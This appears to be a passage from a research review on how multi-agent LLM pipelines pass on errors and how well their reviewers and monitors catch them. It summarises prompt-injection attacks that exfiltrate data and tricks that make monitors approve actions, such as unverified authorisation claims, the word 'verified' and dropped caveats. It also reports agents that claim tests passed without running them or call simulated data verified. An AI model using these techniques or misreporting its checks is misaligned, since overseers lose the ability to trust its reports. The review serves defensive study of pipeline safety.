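One study tested three ways to protect a delegating system in a real coding tool. The first added a verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record. The second added a verifier that was told only that the folder might be unreliable. The third instructed the orchestrator to read the record itself.

| Protection | Harmful revisions in 40 trials |
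|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Verifier that requires a quotation | 3 |
| Suspicious verifier | 1 |
| Orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 |

Both verifiers clearly reduced harm. Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion was enough here and that the quotation was not what made the difference. The data support the first conclusion better than the second. With 40 trials each, the true rates could be as high as 20% for the quoting verifier and 13% for the suspicious one, so the study could have missed a considerable difference in either direction. Requiring a quotation may also work partly by making the sub-agent more suspicious, or by making it reread a record it had skimmed.

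In the simulations, a verifier that quoted the source passage eliminated harmful revisions in all three models tested. A verifier that only asserted the right answer worked about as well for two of the models but worse for GPT-4o-mini. However, that verifier already had the right answer, which an agent that is merely suspicious doesn't have.

The comparison in the coding tool also couldn't measure false alarms, because every trial contained a forgery. As with the sceptical prompt for images, suspicion may only have made a verifier more likely to reject any document, genuine or forged. A fair test would include genuine corrections, with proper dates and accession lines, and count how often each verifier rejected them.

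## Reviewers that cannot see the source

A verifier can only quote records it can open. In many pipelines, the reviewer receives only the finished draft. It can check whether the statements agree with one another and with what the model learned in training, but little else. A false figure that passes both checks will look correct to the reviewer, whatever its role description says.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from financial analysis. A researcher agent reads Boeing's accounts and reports the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent compares the false figure with the previous year's and calculates a rise of 8.3%. A writer agent turns this into a sentence about cost pressure and supply-chain disruption, and a reviewer agent approves the report as well reasoned.

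A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. With the true figure, costs fell by about 4%, so the report explains a rise that didn't happen. A reviewer that recalculated the percentage would find it correct, because the analyst calculated it correctly from a wrong number. A consistency check helps only if the text still contains something that contradicts the false figure. For example, revenue minus gross profit equals the cost of goods sold, so a report that gave both would expose the error. If a writer cuts those two figures to make the report more readable, the reviewer can no longer make this check.

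### Detection along the chain

Singh and Pawar built this four-agent pipeline on GPT-4o-mini and gave it 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about companies' official filings. Before the analyst read the researcher's output, a program changed two or three numbers for each question, 346 in total. It shifted amounts of money by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. The analyst, writer and reviewer had no access to the filings.

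Two detectors then examined every agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which could not see the source either and had to flag suspicious claims as a forensic auditor would. The other was a program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Planted errors flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
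| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst and the writer reworked the text, and the reviewer's edits made little difference. In the final reports, neither detector flagged 82 of the 346 errors (24%). The paper gives no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, so part of the model's success may come from a low threshold for calling a number suspicious.

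Singh and Pawar also tried four other models on the researcher's output, where the errors were still plain numbers. Llama 3 70B flagged 51% of them and Qwen3.5-397B flagged 87%. All the models spotted changed percentages more easily than changed amounts of money. This makes sense if they were judging plausibility, because an impossible profit margin stands out more than a large manufacturer's costs being a fifth too high.

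The researchers conclude that there is a built-in limit to how many errors a reviewer can detect without the source. There must be one, because no reader can spot a false number that fits everything else it knows. But the results do not show where that limit is. The best model flagged 86% of the changed amounts of money, so it probably relied on more than whether each amount was plausible. The researcher's notes may have contained other figures that conflicted with the planted ones, or the model may have learned the accounts of well-known companies in training.

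### Hidden errors and missing errors

An error can escape detection because the text disguises it or because it is no longer in the text. Another of Singh and Pawar's experiments helps to distinguish these cases. They ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks and recorded how many planted values remained after each agent. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives a relay rate for each role:

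| Agent | Planted values in its input | Planted values in its output | Relay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 96.8% | 92.2% | 95% |
| Writer | 92.2% | 65.9% | 71% |
| Reviewer | 65.9% | 60.7% | 92% |

(The first figure is below 100% because the matching program could not recognise some values written in different units.)

All three agents ran on the same model, but the writer removed far more of the planted numbers than the reviewer did. The writer was not told to look for errors. It had to write a narrative of 300 to 500 words, which has room for only some of the figures, so it presumably dropped many correct numbers too.

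These omissions make the fall in GPT-4o's detection rate hard to interpret, because the study counts a planted number as undetected even when the writer left it out and GPT-4o could not have flagged it. If the GPT-4o-mini pipeline dropped planted values as often as the Gemini pipeline did, then out of every 100 planted errors, 60.7 remained in the final report and GPT-4o flagged 50.9 of them. That is 84%, compared with 74% in the researcher's output, so the remaining errors would not have become harder to detect. The two pipelines used different models and may have dropped values at different rates, but the published decline alone does not prove that rewriting hides errors.

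The count of surviving values has the opposite weakness, because it appears to search only for the planted number. If the final report says costs rose by 8.3% but omits the $71.2 billion, the error does not count as surviving, even though the reader still gets a false conclusion. A better measure would compare every claim in the final report with the filing. It could then distinguish errors that remain in their original form, those that remain only through their consequences, and those that have disappeared.

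### Timing and the power to correct

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline. One had no checks, another had a check after the reviewer, and the last had a check at every handoff. Every check used the same program, which compared numbers with reference values. At a handoff, it marked a false number and told the next agent to use the correct one.

| | No checks | Final check | Check at every handoff |
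|---|---|---|---|
| Planted values in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any planted value | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Output quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The researchers conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of whether a check can lead to corrections. The checks at the handoffs came earlier and could also lead to corrections, whereas the final check ran after the last agent had finished and could not change the report. The final check could not have reduced the number of surviving errors even if it had detected them all, just as a verifier has a relay rate of 1 in the recursion when nothing acts on its verdicts. The difference of 2.3 percentage points between the first two columns must therefore be variation between runs.

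A late check that could send reports back might have done well. In the GPT-4o-mini pipeline, the matching program still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the reviewer's output. The program had some advantages, including access to the researcher's original text, but this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the evidence needed for a late check no longer exists. A fair test would let the final check return the report to the writer with the correct values.

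Early correction does have one clear advantage. If the analyst receives the right cost, the growth rate and the explanation built on it will also be right. Whoever corrects the error later has to find and fix every statement that depended on the false number.

The loss in quality is also less certain than it looks. Singh and Pawar compare 3.93 with 4.44, a drop of about half a point. But scores in the first two columns differ by 0.28, even though the same process produced both sets of reports, since the final check could not alter them. The drop is only 0.23 when measured against the pipeline without checks.

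Like the reviewer, the grader judged internal consistency without seeing the filings, so it could reward a fluent report containing a false number over an accurate report with a gap. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the false value disappeared but the next agents did not carry the correct one forward, leaving such a gap. The paper classes 54.0% of the planted errors as corrected when every handoff had a check and 26.6% as corrected when there were no checks, so the checks account for only about half of the corrections.

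### Checks that miss the same errors

The three checks at the handoffs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, in that order. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escaped:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

If the checks had missed errors independently, 10.6% of the errors would have passed all three. More than twice that share, 23.1%, did. The researchers compare their prediction with the 16.2% of values that remained in the final report, but 23.1% is the better comparison because the writer's omissions also lowered the 16.2% figure.

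The gap probably arose because the checks tended to miss the same errors. Each check ran the same program on a new version of the same text, so a value in a format the program could not match had a good chance of passing every time. The first check missed 85 errors. The later two together caught only about 5 of these, whereas independent checks with the same detection rates would have caught about 48.

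The later checks must therefore have mostly repeated warnings about errors that the first had already flagged. The analyst often kept a number despite the warning. Although the first check flagged three-quarters of the errors, 70.2% of the planted values were still in the analyst's output. The share fell to 24.6% in the writer's output, after another check, so repeating a warning may have helped even though it added almost no new information.

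The last check's 89.3% escape rate also seems to count errors that were no longer in the text it read. The width of the published confidence intervals suggests that Singh and Pawar divided by all 346 errors at every handoff, but only about 85 of the planted values remained by then. The last check caught roughly 37 errors, or 44% of that number. That would make the escape rate weaker evidence for their view that errors become nearly impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. They advise developers with a limited budget to check the first handoff, which is plausible, but they never ran a pipeline with only that check.

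### A critic with the whole question

A reviewer that has the information it needs may still not use it well. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a planner, an executor and a critic on multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and school subjects. The planner proposed an answer, the executor gave its own after seeing the planner's, and the critic gave the final answer after seeing both. The critic also saw the question, so it could solve the problem from scratch.

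Barrak counted how often each critic replaced a wrong answer with a right one (repair) or a right answer with a wrong one (harm):

| Critic | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The paper does not give the denominators for these percentages, which could determine whether a critic helps or hurts. If both are shares of all questions, the Claude critic repaired about three answers per 100 and damaged about two, a small net gain. If the repair rate is instead a share of wrong answers and the harm rate a share of right ones, the result depends on how many answers were already right. For example, if 85 of every 100 were right, the critic would repair about 0.5 answers and damage 1.6, so removing it would improve the pipeline.

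The figures also don't establish that GPT-4o was the best critic, because the critics received answers from different agents, and a critic that follows weaker agents has more errors to repair. When GPT-4o filled all three roles, the later agents sometimes did not improve accuracy. The planners answered 71.4% of the logic questions and 89.0% of the programming questions correctly, and the full pipeline finished with the same percentages. On the school examination questions, accuracy rose from about 60% for the planners to 77% for the full pipeline.

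### A judge that sees a misleading selection

A reviewer can have plenty of genuine evidence but lack the part that would expose a falsehood. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied social-media feeds made of authentic video frames and accurate captions, which an attacker had selected and ordered to suggest something false. For instance, a feed could show residents waiting and then a rescue boat leaving, but omit the evacuation in between, which would suggest that the rescuers abandoned people. A reviewer that checks each post separately will find nothing wrong.

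The researchers showed such feeds to 12 models that can read images and asked whether the false claim was true. In their first responses, the models accepted it in 47% to 79% of 544 cases. A judge model then reviewed the feed along with the first model's verdict, stated confidence and reasons. After this review, 35% to 77% of the false claims were still accepted, depending on the pair of models. The lowest rate came from Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewing verdicts by the same model, which had accepted only 48% at first. GPT-6 Sol improved most, with a GPT-5.4 judge reducing acceptance from 62% to 40%. A majority vote over five responses from the same model barely helped.

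Providing the missing context seems to help much more than adding another opinion. When the same models saw frames sampled from the whole recording in their original order, they accepted the false claims in only 1% to 19% of cases. A judge with the full recording would probably do well too, but Hu and colleagues don't report testing this.

A smaller experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the role. Qwen3-VL-8B served as both first reader and judge on 72 feeds about emergencies, and the researchers varied what the judge could see. Converting their percentages into numbers of cases gives:

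| Who decided, and from what | False claims accepted | Accepted with high confidence | First verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, from the feed | 53 | 53 | – |
| Judge, from the feed | 53 | 53 | 16 |
| Judge, from the feed and the verdicts | 50 | 22 | 11 |
| Judge, from the feed and the full reports | 49 | 49 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the same model saw the same evidence but was asked either to read the feed for a user or to judge whether the evidence supported the claim. Switching from reader to judge had no net effect, because it corrected eight errors and introduced eight new ones.

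The judge agreed with the first reader more often when it was given that reader's report. It introduced fewer errors of its own but also corrected slightly fewer. It rejected 6 to 8 of 72 true claims in each of the three settings, so the reports did not make it noticeably more suspicious in general.

The reasons and confidence scores hardly reduced the number of errors but raised the number of confident errors from 22 to 49. Hu and colleagues warn that a deceived agent's reasoning can lend credibility to the falsehood. But the judge was equally confident in its errors when it had seen no report at all (second row). Perhaps the bare verdicts lowered its confidence and the reasons restored it. The experiment covers only one model, and the judge received the reasons and confidence scores together, so their effects cannot be separated.

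### Reports that a check took place

Some pipelines accept a statement that someone has checked the work instead of requiring the check itself. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) discuss software development in which agents write code and people approve it. They distinguish a coordination contract, which establishes that an agent followed the agreed procedure, from a verification contract, which establishes that its output is correct.

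In their example, the coordinating software treats a task as finished when the output contains a completion marker, no sub-tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. None of these conditions involves running the code. A later program accepts the work if the output contains a line stating that the tests passed, but an agent could write the same line without running them. Giving an earlier agent a more sceptical role would not fix this, because the later program checks only whether the line is present. That program would have to run the tests itself or get the result directly from the software that ran them.

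Romanchuk and Bondar argue that human reviewers make a similar substitution when agents produce more code than people can read. The reviewer sees that the automated tests passed and approves the change without studying it. Adding tests could then reduce inspection of the code, because test results are quicker to read. The approval record looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the code. Romanchuk and Bondar argue conceptually, using schematic examples, and do not estimate how often checks fail this way.

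### Contradicting evidence that nobody used

The failures so far include checks that lacked the source, checks that could not change anything and checks that never happened. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems that has terms for some of these differences. It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups, one of which is task verification. The researchers report that they developed it from 150 transcripts and that their annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

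The verification group contains premature termination, missing or incomplete verification, and incorrect verification, in which an agent approves faulty output. The reviewer of the Boeing report probably belongs under incorrect verification, although it did the only check it could. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that gave a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had substance. The paper attributes this partly to the pipeline's fixed sequence, which gave later stages no chance to check earlier work.

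*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) divides verification failures more finely, for teams whose members hold private information. Its categories include never rechecking a claim, relying on unchecked corroboration, detecting a problem to no effect, and failing to draw a conclusion. The last two help diagnose pipelines because better access to sources would not necessarily fix them.

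Incorrect verification is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, with gaps of at least 40 percentage points for two other models. Some of this difference is true by definition, since an agent can approve faulty output only if there is faulty output to approve. The figures therefore don't show how many failures a better verifier would have prevented.

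The label also gives little indication of what the verifier should have examined. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems and found incorrect verification in 44. Of those 44, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A verifier might catch an invented fact by asking where the claim came from, but to catch a defective task description it would have needed to see the user's original request.

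In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so these figures do not measure how often agents overlook contradicting evidence in general. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected the mistake would mostly have succeeded and so been excluded. A language model, Claude, made the annotations, and the paper reports no comparison with human annotators working from the same instructions. An annotator who knows that a run failed may also find a contradiction more obvious than it was to the agent during the task.

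Some part of the system flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the false information. Typically, an orchestrator noticed that the agents were repeating themselves and made a new plan, but the plan kept the mistaken belief that had caused the repetition. The annotator thought an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 70 runs. Nobody has rerun the tasks with such a judge, and several of the original agents had read the same evidence without acting on it.

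## How a message's label and stated status affect its reception

An agent's response to a claim can depend on how the claim reaches it, as well as on the agent's role and evidence. The same sentence may arrive as a user's request, a tool's output or part of the agent's own reasoning, and it may come with a note that someone checked it. In Wang and Mannby's tests, an identical false report fooled models more often when it came as a sub-agent's result than as a peer's message. Other researchers have kept a claim's wording fixed and changed its label or stated status.

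### Labels and the ranking of sources

The software around a model uses a chat template to join the messages into one text, with markers that label the source of each. The usual labels are *system* for the developer's instructions, *user* for the person's messages, *assistant* for the model's own replies, and *tool* for material such as search results and files. Models that reason before answering also have a label for that reasoning.

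A model respects a message's label and stated status only as far as it has been trained to. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a message's label determines how much authority its instructions have. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this hierarchy as one in which system messages outrank user messages, and models should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

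None of these labels means "another agent". An orchestrator's request usually reaches a sub-agent as a user message, and the sub-agent's report usually comes back as tool output. Under the hierarchy, the orchestrator should use the information in the report and ignore any commands. The header that Claude Code puts on these reports states much the same rule. But the hierarchy only covers which instructions to obey, so a model can follow it and still believe a false figure.

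### An agent's own reasoning and outside messages

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to reject a wrong claim when the claim seems to come from someone else. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept 30 tasks in which the model carried on without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some trials, the wrong step appeared only in the reasoning. In others, the researchers also repeated it word for word as a user message, as calculator output, or in a system message marked as memory.

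The table gives the share of arithmetic tasks in which the model explicitly rejected the wrong step:

| Model | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool output | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |

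Across nine models and three kinds of problem, at least one outside label raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The researchers chose tasks in which the model had at first missed the error, so these figures do not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in general.

The labels did not measurably improve the final answers. When the wrong step appeared only in its reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 17% of trials but still reached the right answer in 77%, because it often recalculated without comment. With the memory label, its share of right answers rose to 80%, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 70% to 57%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 30 tasks the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

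How much this matters depends on the agent's job. Correcting a mistake silently does little harm when an agent only has to give an answer, but it makes a verifier useless to the rest of the pipeline, because the wrong claim stays in the text and isn't flagged for later agents.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as open to rejection. Their controls support this. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its reasoning might contain errors lowered the rate of explicit rejection, and adding a second copy of the wrong step to the reasoning raised that rate only from 17% to 23%.

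They attribute the effect to the role label, but other controls suggest that the word "memory" caused much of it. Plain brackets around the repeated claim produced a rate of 33%. A system message produced 30% with a nonsense word in place of "memory" and 63% with the word "retrieved". The system label alone therefore had no more effect than brackets.

Labeling a false claim as coming from an outside source also made models less likely to adopt it, but a one-sentence instruction could largely remove this protection. In a test on arithmetic tasks that it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim in 83% of trials when the claim was labeled as its own reasoning, and in at most 3% when it was labeled as an outside message. The 83% is surprising, given how often the same model reached the right answer in the main experiment. When the researchers labeled the claim as memory, one of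 the outside labels, and told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose from 3% to 70%. Telling a writer agent in its role description to rely on the collector's notes is a milder version of the same instruction.

An older study, *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. The researchers took questions that six models could answer correctly and showed the models a paragraph supporting a wrong answer. Five of the models adopted the wrong answer more often when the paragraph appeared as a user message than when it appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, while Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite. The researchers also tested four models before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. At that stage, all four were most easily misled by text presented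 as the assistant's, and tuning reversed this in three of them.

The two results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues asked models to look for errors in short claims that the models could check by reasoning, whereas Han and colleagues gave models a paragraph of false information and asked only for the correct answer. Perhaps a user label mainly draws a model's attention to a claim, and the model's instructions determine whether it examines the claim or uses it.

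### When style overrides the label

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell asked whether models internally represent a text's source as its label specifies. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the label. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from differences in the activations that the labels caused.

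They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. That probability was still 83% after they removed every label. It was 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's, and the probe gave the same words only a 2% probability of being the user's. Similarly, when text that sounded like a user arrived as tool output in other models, the probes gave it only a 9% to 20% probability of being tool output.

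This measure also predicted whether the model would obey planted text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out confidential data, Ye and colleagues measured, before the model had written anything, how far it mistook the planted text for the user's. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% of the time in the group with the most. This correlation does not prove that confusion causes obedience, because text that resembles a user's message may also be more effective for other reasons.

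In another test, planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded in 61% of attempts. After the researchers had the text reworded to remove that style but keep the argument, it succeeded in 10%. Rewording by a summariser might weaken a planted instruction in the same way, even if the summariser keeps the content. That could help explain Mahoney and colleagues' finding that summarising agents often dilute such instructions.

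Labels probably had more effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion* because an arithmetic statement has little style of its own to counteract them. In both studies, ordinary words also had some of the effect that developers expect labels to have.

### Losing the word "unverified"

A message can also state whether anyone has checked its contents. *Silence Is Endorsement* measures how the loss of this information affects a monitor, an agent that approves or refuses actions. The main test used 40 actions that would be legitimate only with real permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each request came with one of four notes:

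- *No claim*: nothing about permission.
- *Unverified*: the planner asserts that the action is authorised, marked as unverified.
- *Bare*: the action is authorised.
- *Verified*: the same statement, marked as verified.

The monitors approved the actions at these rates:

| Monitor | No claim | Unverified | Bare | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
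| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top four monitors approved fewer actions with a claim of permission marked as unverified than with no claim, as expected if the word "unverified" makes them suspicious. The other monitors approved more actions whenever permission was mentioned, even if the claim was marked as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions without a claim and 99% with a claim marked as unverified. With this monitor, a pipeline would gain almost nothing from preserving the marking perfectly.

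The unverified note also names the planner as the source, so the bare note differs from it in two ways. In a separate test of the wording, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the actions when the note said only that the requester had reported the permission, compared with 16% when it said "unverified". Naming the source of a claim is therefore a poor substitute for labeling the claim as unverified. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero in all three monitors given one.

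Adding the word "verified" had little effect on these actions, because most monitors already accepted the claim without it. It made more difference with clearly harmful requests from the WildGuard test set. Averaged over nine monitors, approval rose from 16% without a claim to 30% when a note said a supervisor had authorised the request, and to 37% when the note added "verified". For unsafe tool use from the ATBench test set, the rates were 53%, 74% and 76%. Nobody had verified anything in these tests, so the word alone produced the extra approvals. Sidot's pipeline was similarly vulnerable to false claims of prior approval.

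These tests all concerned permission, and a monitor usually has no independent knowledge of what a supervisor allowed. The word "verified" might have less effect on how a receiver treats a false statement of fact, because the receiver sometimes knows something that contradicts it.

### How ordinary agents drop the marking

To see how often the marking disappears without an attacker, the study had models rewrite marked notes in two relaying roles. A summariser turned the note into a handoff, and a memory compressor shortened it for storage. Two stronger models then judged whether the result still conveyed that nobody had verified the claim. Four of the models served in both roles:

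| Model | Status lost as summariser | Status lost as memory compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 45 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 30 of 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 18 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5–7 of 12 | 33 of 50 |

Llama-3.1-8B never lost a message's stated status in one role and nearly always lost it in the other, although both roles, summarising and compressing memory, involve shortening text. The instructions and scenarios also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the role's wording. Still, testing this model as a summariser would have given a badly wrong picture of how it preserves status when compressing memory.

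In a full pipeline, a summariser and a memory compressor rewrote the note before one of three monitors read it. The monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the marking was intact, but between 57% and 81% after the rewriting removed it. They also rejected between 47% and 100% of routine, safe requests with the marking intact, and none after the rewriting. Because the marking had made the monitors reject safe requests as well as risky actions, losing it seems to have lowered their threshold for approval more than it worsened their ability to tell risky actions from safe ones.

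Replacing the summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the better Llama-3.1-8B helped less than expected. The share of notes that kept some wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%, but the monitors' approval of risky actions fell by only about 10 percentage points, to between 43% and 48%. The summaries tended to state the authorisation in the main clause and mention the missing verification at the end.

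Telling the monitor to accept permission only if someone had verified it, and otherwise to refuse or escalate the request, had mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B no longer approved more actions when the marking was missing. But the missing marking had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B than before, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected many safe requests even when the note said "verified". The milder warning that Becker and colleagues tested had no such measurable downside.

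Instructing the summariser to preserve the status of each claim removed the effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and reduced it for the Qwen models. Changing the instructions of the agent that drops a caveat may therefore work better than changing those of the agent that needs it.

### Keeping status outside the prose

*Silence Is Endorsement* recommends that pipelines carry a claim's status as structured data attached to the claim, which the monitor reads directly before it approves anything. The study does not build such a system, but it does test a weak version, in which the status is a named field or a tag inside text that a summariser then rewrites. The ranges below come from two annotators who judged how often the status stayed attached to the claim:

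| Summariser | Ordinary prose | Named field (JSON) | Bracketed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23–35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20–25% | 85–88% | 35–42% |

The format that worked best for one summariser worked worst or nearly worst for the other. A structured field is dependable only if ordinary software copies it at each handoff and no language model can rewrite it.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes proof-carrying messages, a protocol that labels claims about what agents have done according to where the evidence came from. An agent's tool calls go through a separate service, which records them in a log that the agent cannot write to. The log marks a test result as the agent's own word if the agent ran the tests and reported that they passed, and as independent evidence if a separate program ran them and reported the result.

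When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log entries that support each claim and cryptographic proof that those entries belong to the log. The receiver's software checks both and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the sender's report never counts as proven. This would prevent the error in Romanchuk and Bondar's example, where a program accepted work because the output contained a statement that the tests had passed.

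Ghosh tried the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. It rejected 626 of those 712, let 76 through with a notice that something in the message was unproven, and accepted 10. The 10 it accepted all cited a real test run that had passed before a change to the code made the tests fail. A2A, a widely used protocol for messages between agents, does not check such claims and accepted all 712. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the result is better evidence about the kinds of lie he anticipated than about others. The notice on the 76 flagged messages may also fail to help if the receiving software passes it to a language model as text, because the model may disregard it, as several monitors disregarded "unverified".

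This kind of proof cannot establish some claims. A log entry shows that an event happened, but later events may have undone it. The sender chooses which entries to disclose, so it cannot prove that something did not happen. The protocol does not make a sender's intentions trustworthy, and it gives no protection if someone compromises the signer. A record of reading a page also does not establish that the page is right. In the air-purifier example, the collector could prove that it had opened the parents' forum, but not that the manufacturer had recalled the purifier.

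A signature alone does not show that a message is true. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of that year's incidents with autonomous agents, describes agents that used signatures to check who had written a message but still based their plans on a false belief that a scorer would inspect the record of their work. They had read this in a document and confirmed it to one another.

### Trust built on a partner's record

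An agent that works with the same partner repeatedly can also judge a message by how reliable its sender has been. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows one part. For the other parts, it sees only which teammates have endorsed an answer, unless it pays a coin to open the puzzle and solve it itself. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

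Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen counted how many checks the models made per game, compared with the same model without any memory of earlier games:

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
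| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models made roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks when the partner had a clean record. Chen interprets this as trust in the partner, but the counts include checks on all teammates. Even without memory, only 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on the scripted partner. Most of the reduction for these two models therefore came from checking copies of themselves less, and they may have learned to trust the team as a whole.

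After a failure, some models targeted their checks more than others. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner who had made an early mistake, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, while the two Claude models spread their checks over the team as before. Timing also mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two mistakes in successive games but 24% after two mistakes far apart, about the same as with no history.

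If reviewers in a pipeline behave similarly, their relay rate will rise as an upstream agent builds a good record. This saves effort while new tasks resemble the old ones. But a collector that has accurately reported fifty honest pages can still copy a planted falsehood from the next, and by then the reviewer will be checking its work less.

Constant checking had a downside in the game too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reduced its checks, earned the least in every scenario in which the partner made mistakes. Rounds in which nobody volunteered a password caused 99% of its deaths, and very few came from trusting a wrong answer. The penalty was this large because of the game's rules. A pipeline that can wait for a slow reviewer would still have to run the extra checks, but it would not lose an agent every time the reviewer hesitated.

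## Position and powers: planners, executors and approvers

If a collector copies a planted instruction into its notes, the damage depends on what the agents that read the notes can do. Suppose the school in the air-purifier example adds a purchasing agent that can place orders. A seller hides an instruction on its web page to order a year's supply of filters, the collector copies it, and the purchasing agent places the order. Of the three, only the purchasing agent has authority to spend the school's money, and it has used that authority to carry out the seller's instruction.

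This is the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges (the deputy) acts on a request from one that lacks them. An ordinary permission check doesn't prevent it, because the software checks only whether the purchasing agent is allowed to place orders, which it is. To stop this order, the software would also have to identify whose request the agent was carrying out.

### Persuading the agent that has the tool

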